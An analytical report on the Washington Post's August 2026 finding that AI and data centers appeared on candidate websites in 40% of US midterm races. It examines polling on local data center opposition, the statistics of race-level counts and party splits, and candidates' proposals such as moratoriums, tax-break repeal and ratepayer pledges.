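# The August 2026 finding that AI was an issue in 40% of US election races

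## How data centers became a political subject, up to July 2026

In August 2026 the Washington Post published a count of the subjects that candidates in the US midterm elections listed on their campaign websites. AI and data centers came up in 40% of races, counting each contest for an office, with all its candidates, as one race. Israel came up in fewer contests, as did the subject of race and racism. News sites reported the 40% figure as evidence that AI was a "major issue" in the elections.

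On November 3, 2026, Americans voted in the midterms, the elections held halfway through a president's four-year term. They elected all 435 members of the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate, and many governors and other state and local officials. The local offices matter more than usual for this subject because county boards and city councils often decide whether a company may build a data center on a particular site.

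A data center is a building full of computers that train and run AI models and other online services. It uses a lot of electricity and often needs water for cooling. *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (Levy, 2026) traces the current boom to late 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT and demand for such products grew rapidly. Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to spend more than $700 billion on US data centers in 2026. Developers looked for huge tracts of land in rural areas, where conservative farmers and ranchers ended up on the same side as left-leaning environmental groups.

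Neighbors complained about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland. Which complaint comes first depends on how the pollster asks. In April 2026 the polling company Gallup asked opponents of data centers to give their reasons in their own words. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that 18% each named water and energy use, 16% named pollution, including noise, and about one in five named economic costs such as higher bills. When the news organization Politico's pollster instead gave people a list of drawbacks, higher electricity prices and the risk of blackouts ranked highest, according to *What do people know about data centers* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026). *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (Harvard's Salata Institute, 2026) put the effect on community life ahead of power bills.

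The evidence that data centers raise electricity bills is mixed. US electricity prices rose 6.7% in 2025, faster than inflation, but Plautz and Marshall note that storms and repairs to old equipment account for part of the increase. They cite a consultant, Matthew DeCourcey, whose study found no national effect so far but found a link to higher prices in PJM, the large grid that covers parts of the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic. Data centers also bring tax revenue and jobs. Building trades unions support the projects for the construction work, and 55% of the people who told Gallup they would welcome a data center nearby gave jobs as a reason.

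Through most of 2025, fights over data centers were local. Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks the opposition, counted $98 billion of construction that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of that year. In October 2025, a Republican and a Democrat competing for a county board seat in northern Virginia both told voters they wanted to stop all new data centers. Semafor's *As electricity bills rise, candidates in both parties blame data centers*, which covered their debate, judged that the subject dominated local races in Virginia but was not yet a flashpoint in statewide ones. Fortune (2025) found that the two candidates for governor of New Jersey were already at odds over it that month. The Democrat, Mikie Sherrill, wanted data centers to help pay for the grid, and the Republican, Jack Ciattarelli, wanted to attract more of them.

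### Opinion and salience

A voter's opinion on a subject is different from its salience, which is how much the subject weighs when that voter chooses between candidates. Someone may hate changing the clocks twice a year but never choose a senator because of it. A poll on clock changes would record that opinion without showing how little it affects the person's vote.

Nearly every figure on data centers from before August 2026 measures opinion. Measuring salience, or how much the issue matters to people, requires evidence that they act on their opinions or rank the issue against others. Four signs are available for the 2026 elections: what candidates put on their websites, what campaigns paid to advertise, what voters told pollsters, and how they voted. A television ad is stronger evidence than a line on a website, which costs almost nothing, because the campaign could have spent the money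 on an ad about something else. Polls can measure salience if pollsters ask people what is on their minds, but in most polls on data centers, the pollsters raised the subject themselves. The other three signs are supposed to predict votes, but votes are hard to interpret because a voter picks a person with positions on dozens of subjects. Only a ballot measure, where voters decide a policy question directly, isolates a single subject.

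### How opinion moved

Four pollsters supply most of the evidence, and their questions differ in ways that change the answers.

- Heatmap Pro, an arm of the climate news site Heatmap, first explained to registered voters that data centers "house the servers that power the internet, apps, and artificial intelligence". It then asked whether they would support or oppose one "being built near where you live".
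- Politico's pollster, the London firm Public First, asked adults about a new data center within three miles of their home.
- Gallup asked adults whether they favored or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI. AI Nexus Daily's *Americans do not want AI data centers in their backyards* (2026) gives the sample as 1,000.
- A research center at the University of Pennsylvania asked adult citizens about new data centers in their area. The results are in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

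Two other pages fill gaps in these series. *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*, from Pluribus News, gives Heatmap Pro's figures for August 2025 and May 2026. *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers* (2026), from Electoral-vote.com, gives Politico's figures for July.

| When asked | Pollster | Sample | Support | Oppose | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Heatmap Pro | registered voters | 43% | 42% | Pluribus News |
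| January 16–19, 2026 | Politico | 2,093 adults | 37% | 28% | Plautz and Marshall |
| February 2026 | Heatmap Pro | 2,091 registered voters | 28% | 52% | Heatmap |
| February–March 2026 | Annenberg | adult citizens | 21% | 49% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| March 2–18, 2026 | Gallup | 1,000 adults | 27% | 71% | Jones |
| May 15–28, 2026 | Heatmap Pro | 4,118 registered voters | 21% | 71% | Pluribus News |
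| June 16–July 19, 2026 | Annenberg | 1,320 adult citizens | 14% | 61% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| July 2026 | Politico | adults | 24% | 41% | *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers* |

The pollsters in this column gave respondents different answers to choose from, so the difference between 28% opposed in January and 71% in March does not show a jump in opposition. Gallup offered four answers, from strongly favor to strongly oppose, with no middle option, and almost everyone picked a side. Politico and Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed the idea, and 36% of Politico's respondents did so in January. Annenberg polled at about the same time as Gallup and found 49% opposed, which was 22 points lower. Many people with no settled view probably lean against a data center when a poll has no middle option.

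FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* compared three pollsters' wordings and found less support the closer the data center sounded. Distance cannot explain why Politico found more support than Gallup, though, because Politico asked about a data center three miles from home, which is if anything nearer than Gallup's "in your area".

When Politico published its January poll in February, *The tech industry's political maze on AI data centers* (Bordelon and Miller, 2026) described most voters as "blasé — even mildly positive". The rest of the poll suggests that this support was soft. Roughly a quarter of respondents either did not know what a data center was or got its main function wrong, and 15% chose answers such as a place where the public can play virtual reality games. Among people who could support a local project, 48% switched to opposing it if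 it added $25 to their monthly energy bill. Half of all respondents backed building more data centers in the US when the question was generic. When Public First described the plan as a push by President Trump to develop AI, support among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 fell from 49% to 28%. Barry Rabe, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, told Plautz and Marshall that the Trump and AI labels probably both contributed to the drop. The experiment cannot separate their effects because both labels appeared in the same question.

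Opinion moved in the same direction within every series that asked the question at least twice, which is the stronger evidence. The most quoted figure comes from Heatmap, which reported in May that net support for data centers, the share who support them minus the share who oppose them, had fallen 49 points in nine months. Heatmap Pro's polling put net support at +1 (43 minus 42) in August 2025 and −50 (21 minus 71) in May 2026. That is a fall of 51 points, two more than Heatmap reported, and rounding in the four percentages can just about account for the difference.

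Opposition alone rose by 29 points, from 42% to 71%. The net figure is larger because it counts people who switched sides twice. If one voter in a hundred moves from support to opposition, net support drops by two points. Both figures are correct, but "49 points" doesn't mean that half the country changed its mind. The two measures differed again in the next round of the poll, in August 2026. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reported 75% opposed, a rise of 33 points over the year. Cooper, writing in the American Prospect, gave the change over the same year as 61 points.

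By the same calculation, net support fell from +9 in January to −17 in July in Politico's polling, a swing of 26 points, and from −28 to −47 in about four months in Annenberg's, a swing of 19. These swings are smaller than Heatmap Pro's, but they cover less time and come from questions with a middle option. Some of the opposition may have been conditional. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reported in June on a survey by the consultancy Milltown Partners, and took the results to suggest that many voters were wary of the pace and terms of the buildout but not against data centers altogether. Only 8% of the opponents in that survey said they knew of a data center near their home, so most opponents did not live beside one.

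Politico had found something similar in January. Among people living within a mile of an existing data center, 53% would support another, compared with 31% of those living 20 miles or more away. City dwellers may simply be more used to large buildings, but the result still fits poorly with the idea that opposition spreads as people experience the noise and the bills for themselves.

By July 2026 the public had turned sharply against data centers, but its view of AI was no more negative than before. In Annenberg's surveys, 42% of respondents in the spring and 39% in the summer expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, a difference that was not statistically significant. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. Heavy users of AI were more hopeful about the technology than people who never used it, yet 60% of them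 opposed a local data center, about the same as everyone else. This distinction matters for any figure that counts AI and data centers together, as the Post's did.

Mike Greenfield, who runs Embold Research, which conducts Heatmap Pro's polls, told Pluribus News that the rapid change was "mostly about energy costs", whether or not people were right to blame data centers for them. Charles Franklin, who directs the Marquette Law School poll in Wisconsin, attributed it to one-sided messaging, since data centers had active opponents and hardly any visible defenders. Political scientists have found that opinion moves further when people hear only one side. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) suggests why people who worry about AI might oppose data centers. Citizens have almost no way to stop a company from releasing a model, but a data center needs local permits,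 and residents can attend the hearing.

Neither party's voters wanted data centers nearby, but Democrats were more opposed than Republicans. In Gallup's March poll, 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were strongly opposed, and in Annenberg's summer survey, 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans were opposed to some extent. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) described the subject as becoming more partisan between January and July. Still, Heatmap's May poll found majority support for a national moratorium, a temporary halt on new construction, among both Republicans (55% to 28%) and Democrats (66% to 19%).

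### Whether it mattered to voters yet

Heatmap described its 49-point swing as "underscoring the heightened political salience of the facilities", in a sentence that Futurism quotes. But a swing of any size shows that opinions changed, not that anyone votes on the issue. The share who were strongly opposed, 55% in the same poll, is a somewhat better hint of salience, since people tend to act on strong feelings more than on mild ones.

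Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) predicted in March that AI would become a key concern for voters, citing surveys that showed large majorities for more regulation of AI. The polling company Ipsos similarly found that more than 60% of both Republicans and Democrats agreed that the government should regulate AI and that its development should slow down. But Alec Tyson, the company's lead public affairs pollster, told The Verge in April that when Ipsos simply asked people what was on their minds, AI and data centers "aren't rising to the top of the list", adding "at least not yet". The economy and immigration were taking up people's attention, and he thought a new issue would have to be quite acute to compete with them.

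Of the two, Tyson had the better kind of evidence. People can give any answer to an open question, so a subject they mention is one they thought of ahead of others, whereas a question about AI regulation prompts them to think about it. Politico's January poll supports his view. When respondents picked the top issues facing the country, data centers ranked low and the cost of living came first, at 50%. Nearly half did expect data centers to become a campaign issue in their area, but at some point in the next five years.

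If people dislike data centers because of their electric bills, then some of the concern about data centers is already included in the 50% who said cost of living, and a ranking of issues will understate it. A candidate can campaign on bills and data centers together. The January poll cannot show how much of the cost-of-living worry comes from data centers, and most voters probably could not say either, because bills rose for several reasons at once.

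Tyson and Politico were describing the country as a whole, but voters in places with proposed projects had begun to act. In March, primary voters in Stokes County, North Carolina, removed two county commissioners who had voted days earlier to approve zoning for a large data center, as Heatmap's *Data Centers Are Already Dominating This Year's Elections* reported. In April, voters in Festus, Missouri, voted out four city council members who had backed a $6 billion project. In June, Monterey Park, in the Los Angeles area, approved a ban on data centers by 72 points, according to early returns cited by Pluribus News. The Monterey Park vote is the clearest evidence of the three because it was a ballot measure, although it doesn't show whether voters would have cared about the issue if they hadn't been asked.

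These results did not clearly carry over to higher offices. In the same North Carolina primaries, two congressional candidates backed by AI companies, Democrat Valerie Foushee and Republican Laurie Buckout, beat rivals who had been more critical of local data centers. Voters can directly punish a county commissioner for a zoning vote, but members of Congress do not vote on zoning requests or issue building permits. Voters' complaints about data centers are therefore less connected to what a House or Senate candidate could do in office, and the issue may be less salient in those races.

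Party strategists were nonetheless starting to treat the subject as national. Ken Spain, a former official at the Republican committee that runs House campaigns, told Wilson (2026) in March that the debate was no longer just local and that neither party had settled on how to handle it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by June, lawmakers in both parties who had once promoted data centers as good for their states were backing away from them.

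The same month, in Politico's *Most battleground House races have data centers on the way*, Allen and Baustin (2026) matched records from Data Center Map, a company that tracks the industry, to congressional districts. They found more than 200 data centers planned or under construction across 40 of the 69 competitive House districts.

Competitive districts were only slightly more likely than the average district to have a data center project coming. Forty of the 69 had one, or 58%, compared with 53% of all 435 districts. Business Insider's *The Data Center Boom Is Colliding With the Midterms* (2026), which carried a longer version of the analysis, gives the national total as some 1,500 projects in 232 districts, split almost evenly between the parties. The competitive districts with projects had about five each, compared with six or seven nationally. The analysis shows that candidates in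 most close races could have raised the subject, but not that voters there had noticed it. The Milltown survey, in which so few opponents knew of a data center near home, is a reason to doubt that many had.

William Lawrence, a Democrat, declared his candidacy for Michigan's 7th Congressional District in 2025. He told Keith (2026), in *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines*, that data centers "weren't on our radar" that August. Developers then proposed four in the district, voters kept bringing them up with him, and they became a main part of his platform.

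## The Washington Post's count of candidate websites, August 2026

The Post published its count on August 14, 2026, in an article that the Anchorage Daily News ran the same day as *The unexpected issue dividing parties and midterms candidates* (2026). Reporter Clara Ence Morse helped lead the analysis. The article calls AI an issue that "has never before featured widely in American political life" and describes candidates of both parties competing to propose the toughest crackdown on data centers. Incumbents in close districts were hurrying to publish positions on AI and national security, and progressive Democrats were testing messages about jobs lost to automation.

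Most people who heard of the count learned about it from other outlets. On August 16, the technology news site Gizmodo published *Report on Candidates for Office Finds AI Is More Talked-About Than Racism*, which gave the 40% figure, part of the ranking of subjects, and the differences between the parties. Desjardins and Anderson's PBS segment *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, which aired on August 26, added a few results and an interview with Morse.

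### Which races and which candidates

The Post's article refers to candidates for the House, the Senate and governor, so it appears to leave out county boards and city councils, where voters had already removed officials over data centers.

Americans were due to elect 435 House members, 35 senators and 36 governors in 2026, a total of 506 races. If the Post included all of them, 40% is about 200 races. This is consistent with the article's statement that "hundreds of candidates" had staked out policies on AI.

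Gizmodo and PBS reported the results but said very little about the method. Neither said how many candidates the count covered, when the Post read their websites, how it decided that a website mentioned AI, or what rule it used for counting a race, all of which affect what the 40% means.

The number of candidates depends on whether the Post counted everyone who had run or only those still running. Gizmodo's phrase "current races" could mean either. By mid-August most states had held their primaries, in which each party's voters choose a nominee, but Florida, Massachusetts and New Hampshire had not. A race for a House seat with no incumbent can start with a dozen candidates and end with two.

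Some candidates who were talking about data centers at public meetings by August 2026 may not have listed them online, because many candidates write their issues page when they enter the race and rarely change it. William Lawrence's campaign in Michigan took up data centers only after it had begun, and a less attentive campaign in that position might not have updated its page. The coverage also included no matching figure for 2024 or 2025, so the count alone can't be used to measure how fast the subject had spread.

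The Post could have identified mentions of AI by having reporters read each site, searching for keywords, or using a language model to sort the text. Each method makes some mistakes, and these add up when one mention is enough to count a whole race. If a method wrongly found AI on 2% of websites and every race had four candidates, about 8% of races with no real mention would still be counted.

Gizmodo's wording suggests that one candidate's mention of AI was enough for a race to count. It reported that 40% of races "involve candidates who list AI and data centers as issues on their websites", which most readers would take to mean at least one candidate per race. The Post could still have used a stricter rule. If it had required both candidates in a two-person race to list AI, a 40% result would be far more impressive, because about 63% of candidates would have to list it (0.63 × 0.63 is roughly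 0.40). But the Post would probably have advertised such a demanding rule, so the looser reading is safer.

If the 40% figure counts every race in which at least one candidate listed AI or data centers, then no candidate listed either in the other 60%, or about 300 races.

### How many candidates it takes to reach 40%

The share of races in which at least one candidate mentions AI can be higher than the share of candidates who mention it, and the gap grows with the number of people running. As an illustration that does not use the Post's data, suppose that every race has *n* candidates and that each lists AI with probability *p*, independently of the others. Each candidate leaves AI out with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The share of races with at least one mention is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

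With two candidates in each race, *p* has to be about 22.5% for this to come to 40%. Each candidate then has a 77.5% chance of not mentioning AI, so neither mentions it in 60% of races and at least one does in the other 40%. With more candidates per race, *p* can be lower.

| Candidates in each race | Share who list AI, if they decide independently | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
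|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.5% | 20% | 40% |
| 4 | 12% | 10% | 40% |
| 6 | 8% | 7% | 40% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 40% |

In practice, candidates do not decide independently whether to list AI, because when one attacks a data center, opponents have a reason to take a position too. Morse described this happening in Texas and Ohio, where Democrats attacked Republicans over data centers and the Republicans felt they had to respond with their own proposals. The last two columns of the table allow for any pattern of this kind. The share of candidates who list AI is lowest if each race in the 40% has exactly one such candidate, and highest if every candidate in those races lists it. Only in the second case could the result mean that 40% of candidates listed AI.

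The article's "hundreds of candidates" does not help to choose between the rows, because the total hardly changes with the number of candidates per race. If candidates decide independently whether to list AI, about 230 list it when each of the 506 races has two candidates, which is almost a quarter of all candidates. With six candidates in each race, about 250 list it, which is a twelfth.

Races with more candidates are also more likely to count as mentioning AI. If each candidate has a 12% chance of listing AI, a race with two candidates has a 23% chance of containing a mention, and a race with ten has a 72% chance. The share of races with a mention would then fall between the primaries and November as candidates dropped out, even if the remaining candidates didn't change their websites. So an October count would be hard to compare with the August one unless the Post followed the same candidates.

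### AI's place among other subjects

According to Gizmodo, AI and data centers appeared in more races than cryptocurrency, Israel, manufacturing, or race and racism, but in slightly fewer than guns and gun violence. Neither Gizmodo nor PBS gave percentages for these subjects or said where the economy, health care and immigration stood, so their reports don't show where AI ranked overall.

A clear strength of the ranking is that the Post applied the same test to every subject. Many of the flaws in using website mentions to measure importance affect guns and Israel as much as AI. If the Post's rule inflated the 40% figure for AI, it inflated the figures for the other subjects too.

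This preserves the order of the subjects better than the distances between them. Suppose 70% of candidates listed health care and 22.5% listed AI, in races of two candidates each. Health care would then appear in 91% of races and AI in 40%. Health care would be about three times as common as AI among candidates, but only a little more than twice as common among races. The top subjects are all pushed toward 100%, so a subject in the middle looks closer to them than it is among candidates.

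Even the ranking of subjects can differ between a count by race and a count by candidate if opponents tend to mention the same subject. A subject mentioned by 100 candidates appears in 100 races if none of them are opponents, but in only 50 if they are all pairs of opponents. If candidates take up data centers after their opponents do, as Morse's account of Texas and Ohio suggests, the count by race understates how many candidates raised the subject compared with one like manufacturing, and AI would compare better in a count by candidate.

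The breadth of the category probably raised AI's share. The Post counted AI and data centers as one subject, and Gizmodo's list of the subtopics ranges from children's safety to competition with China. A website that promised lower electric bills near a data center and one that promised to stay ahead of Chinese AI companies both counted toward the 40%. Israel is a much narrower subject. If the Post had grouped it with Ukraine and Iran under "foreign policy", the combined subject might well have ranked above AI.

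Desjardins and Anderson reported that data centers accounted for "the largest share of A.I. policies discussed by far". The share of races with a mention of AI apart from data centers can be at most 40%, and could be much lower. Since the public's views of AI and data centers had moved separately, a combined figure is a poor guide to whether candidates were campaigning on AI itself. A headline that AI was an issue in 40% of races omits data centers, which were the main subject for many of these candidates.

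Gizmodo also reported that AI had become an issue in 90% of states, and PBS put the number at 45 or more. Most of this follows from the 40% figure, so it adds little separate evidence that the subject was national. A state counts if any candidate in any of its races mentions AI. Texas had 40 races for the offices in the count, and North Dakota had one. If 40% of races had a mention and these were scattered across the country at random, North Dakota would have a 40% chance of being on the list and Texas would be almost certain to be on it. Adding up the chances for all 50 states gives about 46, close to the 45 that the Post found. The Post's figure does rule out the possibility that the mentions came only from a handful of states with many data centers.

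### From a website mention to a "major issue"

Gizmodo's headline called AI "more talked-about" than racism or Israel, and the line beneath it called AI and data centers "a major issue in 40% of U.S. races", but the article itself limited the comparison to subjects' "presence on candidate websites". Two days later, InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Загроза чи користь. ШІ став важливішим за расові питання та Ізраїль* (2026) compared the subjects' importance instead. Its title translates as "Threat or benefit. AI has become more important than racial issues and Israel".

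"More talked-about" implies an amount of talk, but the coverage gives no sign that the Post measured this. Gizmodo gives the example of Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, who had a detailed AI policy on his website, titled "First, Do No Harm: AI Under Democracy", and a separate document on data centers. The 40% comes from a yes-or-no test, so all this would count the same as another candidate's single sentence about keeping America ahead in technology. The count also doesn't show whether El-Sayed said more about AI than about health care, or whether he brought up either when he met voters.

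Calling AI a "major issue" also implies that it carried weight in the race. Supporting that claim would require evidence that candidates or voters gave AI priority over other subjects. In September, Lesniewski (2026) reported in *At the Races*, the campaign newsletter of the Washington publication Roll Call, that fears about unregulated AI showed no sign of overtaking the economy as voters' top concern. This conflicts with the idea that AI was deciding elections in two-fifths of the country, but not with the Post's count, because candidates can list a dozen subjects or more on their websites, including AI, even if most voters are thinking about prices.

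Some of the coverage extended the finding from candidates to voters without evidence that voters gave the issue the same priority. שמילוביץ (2026), in *יותר משמעותי מישראל* ("More significant than Israel"), wrote for the Israeli news site Ynet on August 17 that data centers were becoming the main issue for both the candidates and the public. As evidence about the public, the article cited polls, including Gallup's and a Reuters poll in which only a third of Americans supported the current pace of construction. Both polls measured people's opinions without measuring how important the issue was to them.

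Gizmodo made the strongest claim, calling AI a "decisive, life-or-death political issue" in its last paragraph. It cited Heatmap's 49-point swing, which again measures opinion, and specifically opinion about data centers. It also cited J. Stuart Adams, the president of the Utah Senate, who tried to change his image on data centers late in his primary campaign and then unexpectedly lost. His defeat is better evidence than the swing because voters did remove him. But he was running for the state legislature, which is not among the offices the Post's article names, and the defeat alone doesn't show how much data centers contributed to it.

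A website mention is still some evidence. A candidate who lists data centers has raised the subject unprompted, unlike most people polled about it. Candidates also meet far more voters than a reporter does, and they have a strong incentive to judge correctly what those voters want to hear. Morse told PBS that politicians were responding to voters who found data centers less and less acceptable. If she is right, the websites are some indirect evidence of voters' views.

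Websites also cover races that better measures miss. Most House districts are safe for one party and attract few public polls and little television advertising, but almost every serious candidate has a website. The Post could therefore count a challenger with almost no chance of winning a safe district the same way as an incumbent in a close race.

This breadth also has a drawback, because a hopeless challenger has less reason to care what voters want and may list AI out of personal conviction. Under a one-mention rule, that candidate alone adds the race to the 40%, even if the incumbent is certain to win and never mentions AI. Campaigns also write their websites partly for donors, journalists and activists, who are more likely than most voters to read an issues page and to be interested in AI.

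A campaign has little to gain from listing a subject that divides its own supporters, however strongly they feel about it. Israel was such a subject for many Democrats in 2026, so a low count for it may partly reflect candidates' caution. Opposing data centers was much safer, since majorities in both parties did not want one nearby. AI may therefore have come out ahead of Israel because candidates found AI easier to discuss, and the ranking does not show that voters cared about it more. Caution may also have lowered the count for AI among Republicans, because President Trump was still urging mayors and governors to welcome data centers for the jobs and taxes.

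### What the party splits measure

The Post divided AI into subtopics and compared the parties on each. Gizmodo reported seven of these comparisons. The last column below is calculated from Gizmodo's figures.

| Subtopic | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats for each Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad AI harms | 90% | 10% | 9.0 |
| Data centers | 84% | 16% | 5.3 |
| Use of AI by police and the military | 77% | 23% | 3.3 |
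| Safety of children | 76% | 24% | 3.2 |
| Jobs | 72% | 28% | 2.6 |
| Broad AI benefits | 70% | 30% | 2.3 |
| China and national security | 24% | 76% | 0.3 |

The first row could mean that 90% of the candidates who mentioned broad harms were Democrats and 10% were Republicans. It could also mean that 90% of the Democrats who mentioned AI brought up its harms, while 10% of the Republicans who mentioned AI did. Gizmodo wrote that Democrats who made AI an issue spoke about harms "90% of the time, as opposed to 10% for Republicans", which sounds more like the second reading.

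InternetUA stated the second reading outright, writing that among Democratic candidates who raise AI, 90% talk about potential harm, 84% mention data centers and 70% talk about benefits. InternetUA credits another Ukrainian site, NV, but lists the subtopics in Gizmodo's order and ends with the same two examples, Adams and the Heatmap poll. The misreading probably began with Gizmodo's ambiguous sentence and became explicit in translation.

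The percentages appear to show how candidates split by party. All seven pairs add up to exactly 100%, as they must if each pair divides one group of candidates between two parties, leaving out independents and minor parties. If the percentages were instead shares of each party's candidates, no pair would need to add up to 100%. For example, 90% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans could mention harms.

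The PBS report provides a second check. Suppose that InternetUA was right, and that *D* Democrats and *R* Republicans mentioned AI. Then 0.90*D* + 0.10*R* candidates would mention harms, and 0.84*D* + 0.16*R* would mention data centers. If there were more Democrats than Republicans, harms would come out ahead of data centers. If there were more Republicans, China and national security would come first, with 0.24*D* + 0.76*R*. If the numbers were equal, all seven subtopics would tie. No combination puts data centers ahead of every other subtopic, yet Desjardins and Anderson reported that they were the largest subject by far. This isn't quite a proof, since PBS referred to a share of policies and one candidate can propose several policies on data centers, but together with the seven sums it leaves little doubt that InternetUA was wrong.

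The difference matters because a party split does not show how common a subject is in either party. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 700 Democrats and 400 Republicans were running, and that 84 of the Democrats and 16 of the Republicans mentioned data centers. The party split would be 84% to 16%, as in the table, but only 12% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans would have mentioned them. If 420 Democrats and 80 Republicans had done so, the split would be the same, but the shares would be 60% and 20%. In the first case, reading the 84% as a share of Democrats would overstate that share by a factor of seven.

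The example also shows that a party split can exaggerate the gap between parties if one has more candidates. Democrats in it are three times as likely as Republicans to mention data centers (12% against 4%), but because there are 1.75 Democrats running for each Republican, the Democrats who mention data centers outnumber the Republicans who do by more than five to one. Readers can't calculate the difference in behavior from the split without knowing how many candidates each party has. But Morse told PBS that Democrats were "much more likely" to discuss AI on their campaign websites, which suggests that the gap was not just a result of how many Democrats were running.

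Brookings' *Lessons from the 2022 primaries*, an earlier study of what candidates talked about, has an example of the other kind of figure. It reported that 11 Democratic candidates, or 1%, favored open borders. The base was probably all the Democrats running, since 11 rounds to 1% only in a group of about 730 to 2,200. Figures of this kind show that a position was rare within a party. If no Republican favored open borders, the party split among supporters would have been 100% to 0%, which would have made the position look more common among Democrats than it was.

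The Post's figures show that the parties were interested in different parts of the subject, even without the total number of candidates in each party. For each Republican who mentioned data centers there were about 5.3 Democrats, and for each Republican who mentioned China or national security there were about 0.3. The ratio of data center mentions to China or national security mentions was therefore about 17 times as high among Democrats as among Republicans. The missing totals don't change this result because the size of each party's field affects every row of the table in the same way and cancels out when one row is compared with another.

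Democrats made up at least 70% of the candidates in six of the seven rows, because more of them mentioned AI in the first place. Of those six, the row on benefits had the smallest Democratic majority, at 70% to 30%, so that split alone doesn't show that Democrats were more enthusiastic about AI than Republicans. If 700 Democrats and 400 Republicans were running, as in the example above, a Democrat would be only a third more likely than a Republican to mention benefits, but about five times as likely to mention harms.

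The party split does not show which side candidates took. A Democrat who welcomed a data center for the construction jobs and one who wanted to ban it would both be part of the 84%. The Post examined tone separately, in a study of candidates' online posts that Brookings describes. Morse told PBS that AI did not yet have a Republican and a Democratic party line, and that a candidate's stance was harder to predict from ideology than it would be on abortion or immigration.

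## What candidates promised, and who changed position

Most candidates who addressed data centers in the summer of 2026 promised to restrict them. Their proposals ranged from a nationwide halt on construction to a request that companies pay for their own electricity. Candidates also differed in their power to keep these promises, since a governor can tell state agencies to stop issuing permits but a senator can only vote on federal law.

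### How the main proposals would work

The strictest of the common proposals was a moratorium on building AI data centers. Governments take months to write new rules, and a company that gets its permits in the meantime can often build under the old ones, so supporters want to stop approvals first. Semafor reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium in early 2026. *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction* (2026), a press release from an Alabama Democrat's office, describes a bill that would stop large AI data centers from being built or expanded until Congress passes safeguards for workers, communities, natural resources and consumers. The halt would be permanent if Congress never passed them.

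Counties have less power to act. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Hood County, Texas, twice rejected a moratorium in February after a state senator warned that the county had no legal authority to impose one. Hill County approved the state's first moratorium in May and withdrew it a month later, after a developer sued for $100 million.

Some Democrats wanted strict rules for data centers but no moratorium. Milwaukee County Executive David Crowley, a candidate for governor of Wisconsin, argued that a statewide moratorium would take the choice away from towns that wanted a data center. State senator Kelda Roys, a rival for the Democratic nomination, told Semafor that a moratorium bill in the state assembly had nine cosponsors, while a bill to regulate data centers had 49.

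Ending tax breaks for data centers appealed to candidates in both parties. States commonly exempt a data center's computers from sales tax, which saves a lot of money for companies that replace them every few years. Ohio's Republican governor, Mike DeWine, paused new exemptions in May. An outside study had estimated that they reduced Ohio's revenue by over $1 billion in 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Francesca Hong, a socialist legislator running against Crowley and Roys, told voters that Wisconsin was losing about $2 billion to the tax breaks.

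Estimates of lost revenue usually assume that companies would have built the same data centers without the tax break. If half of those data centers would have gone to another state, ending the break would bring in only about half the money. Supporters and opponents of tax breaks therefore disagree mostly about how many projects would leave, which is hard to determine because companies have an incentive to say they would go elsewhere.

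President Trump and his opponents both supported making data centers pay for their own power. Trump's version is a "ratepayer protection pledge", in which companies promise to cover the cost of the power generation and grid upgrades their projects need. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon signed it, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*. Many Democrats wanted a legal requirement with penalties. State commissions set most household electricity rates, so a candidate for Congress who promises to prevent rate increases needs either a new federal law or the states' cooperation.

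Candidates who wrote about AI itself often started with children and jobs. Mallory McMorrow, who ran for the Senate in Michigan before dropping out, wanted to ban cellphones in classrooms and prohibit chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed professionals. Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* covered her plan and those of two House candidates. Alex Bores of New York addressed children's safety, privacy, deepfakes and the testing of the most advanced models, while Luke Bronin of Connecticut proposed retraining for workers and taxes that would spread the wealth AI creates.

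McMorrow also proposed a "token tax" on AI use (Planet Detroit, 2026). Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The tax would pay for worker training and wider access to unemployment insurance, Medicaid and food aid. It would be easy to collect, since AI companies already count tokens and commonly charge by them. But it would fall on a student asking for help with an essay as well as on a company replacing its call center, because a token count doesn't show whether anyone lost a job.

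"Winning the AI race with China" covers both building computing capacity at home as fast as possible, which conflicts with a moratorium on data centers, and keeping advanced chips out of China, which does not. McMorrow, a Democrat, wanted export controls on AI chips, for example. A candidate's position on data centers therefore cannot be inferred from concern about China.

### El-Sayed's two documents and the Republican alternative

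Abdul El-Sayed, the former public health official running for the Senate in Michigan, released the first of his two policy documents in January. *Terms of Engagement for Data Centers* (2026) sets eight conditions:

- Data centers pay for their own energy demand, and utilities pass none of the cost on to other customers.
- Communities get a meaningful say in whether to approve a project.
- Utilities make enforceable commitments to improve the reliability of the grid, using revenue from data centers.
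- Companies create the local jobs they promise or face penalties, and they hire Michigan contractors with registered apprenticeship programs.
- Data centers use closed-loop cooling, which circulates the same water repeatedly.
- Developers sign binding agreements to provide local benefits, such as buried power lines and better water treatment.
- Utilities do not use data centers as a reason to weaken or avoid clean energy laws.
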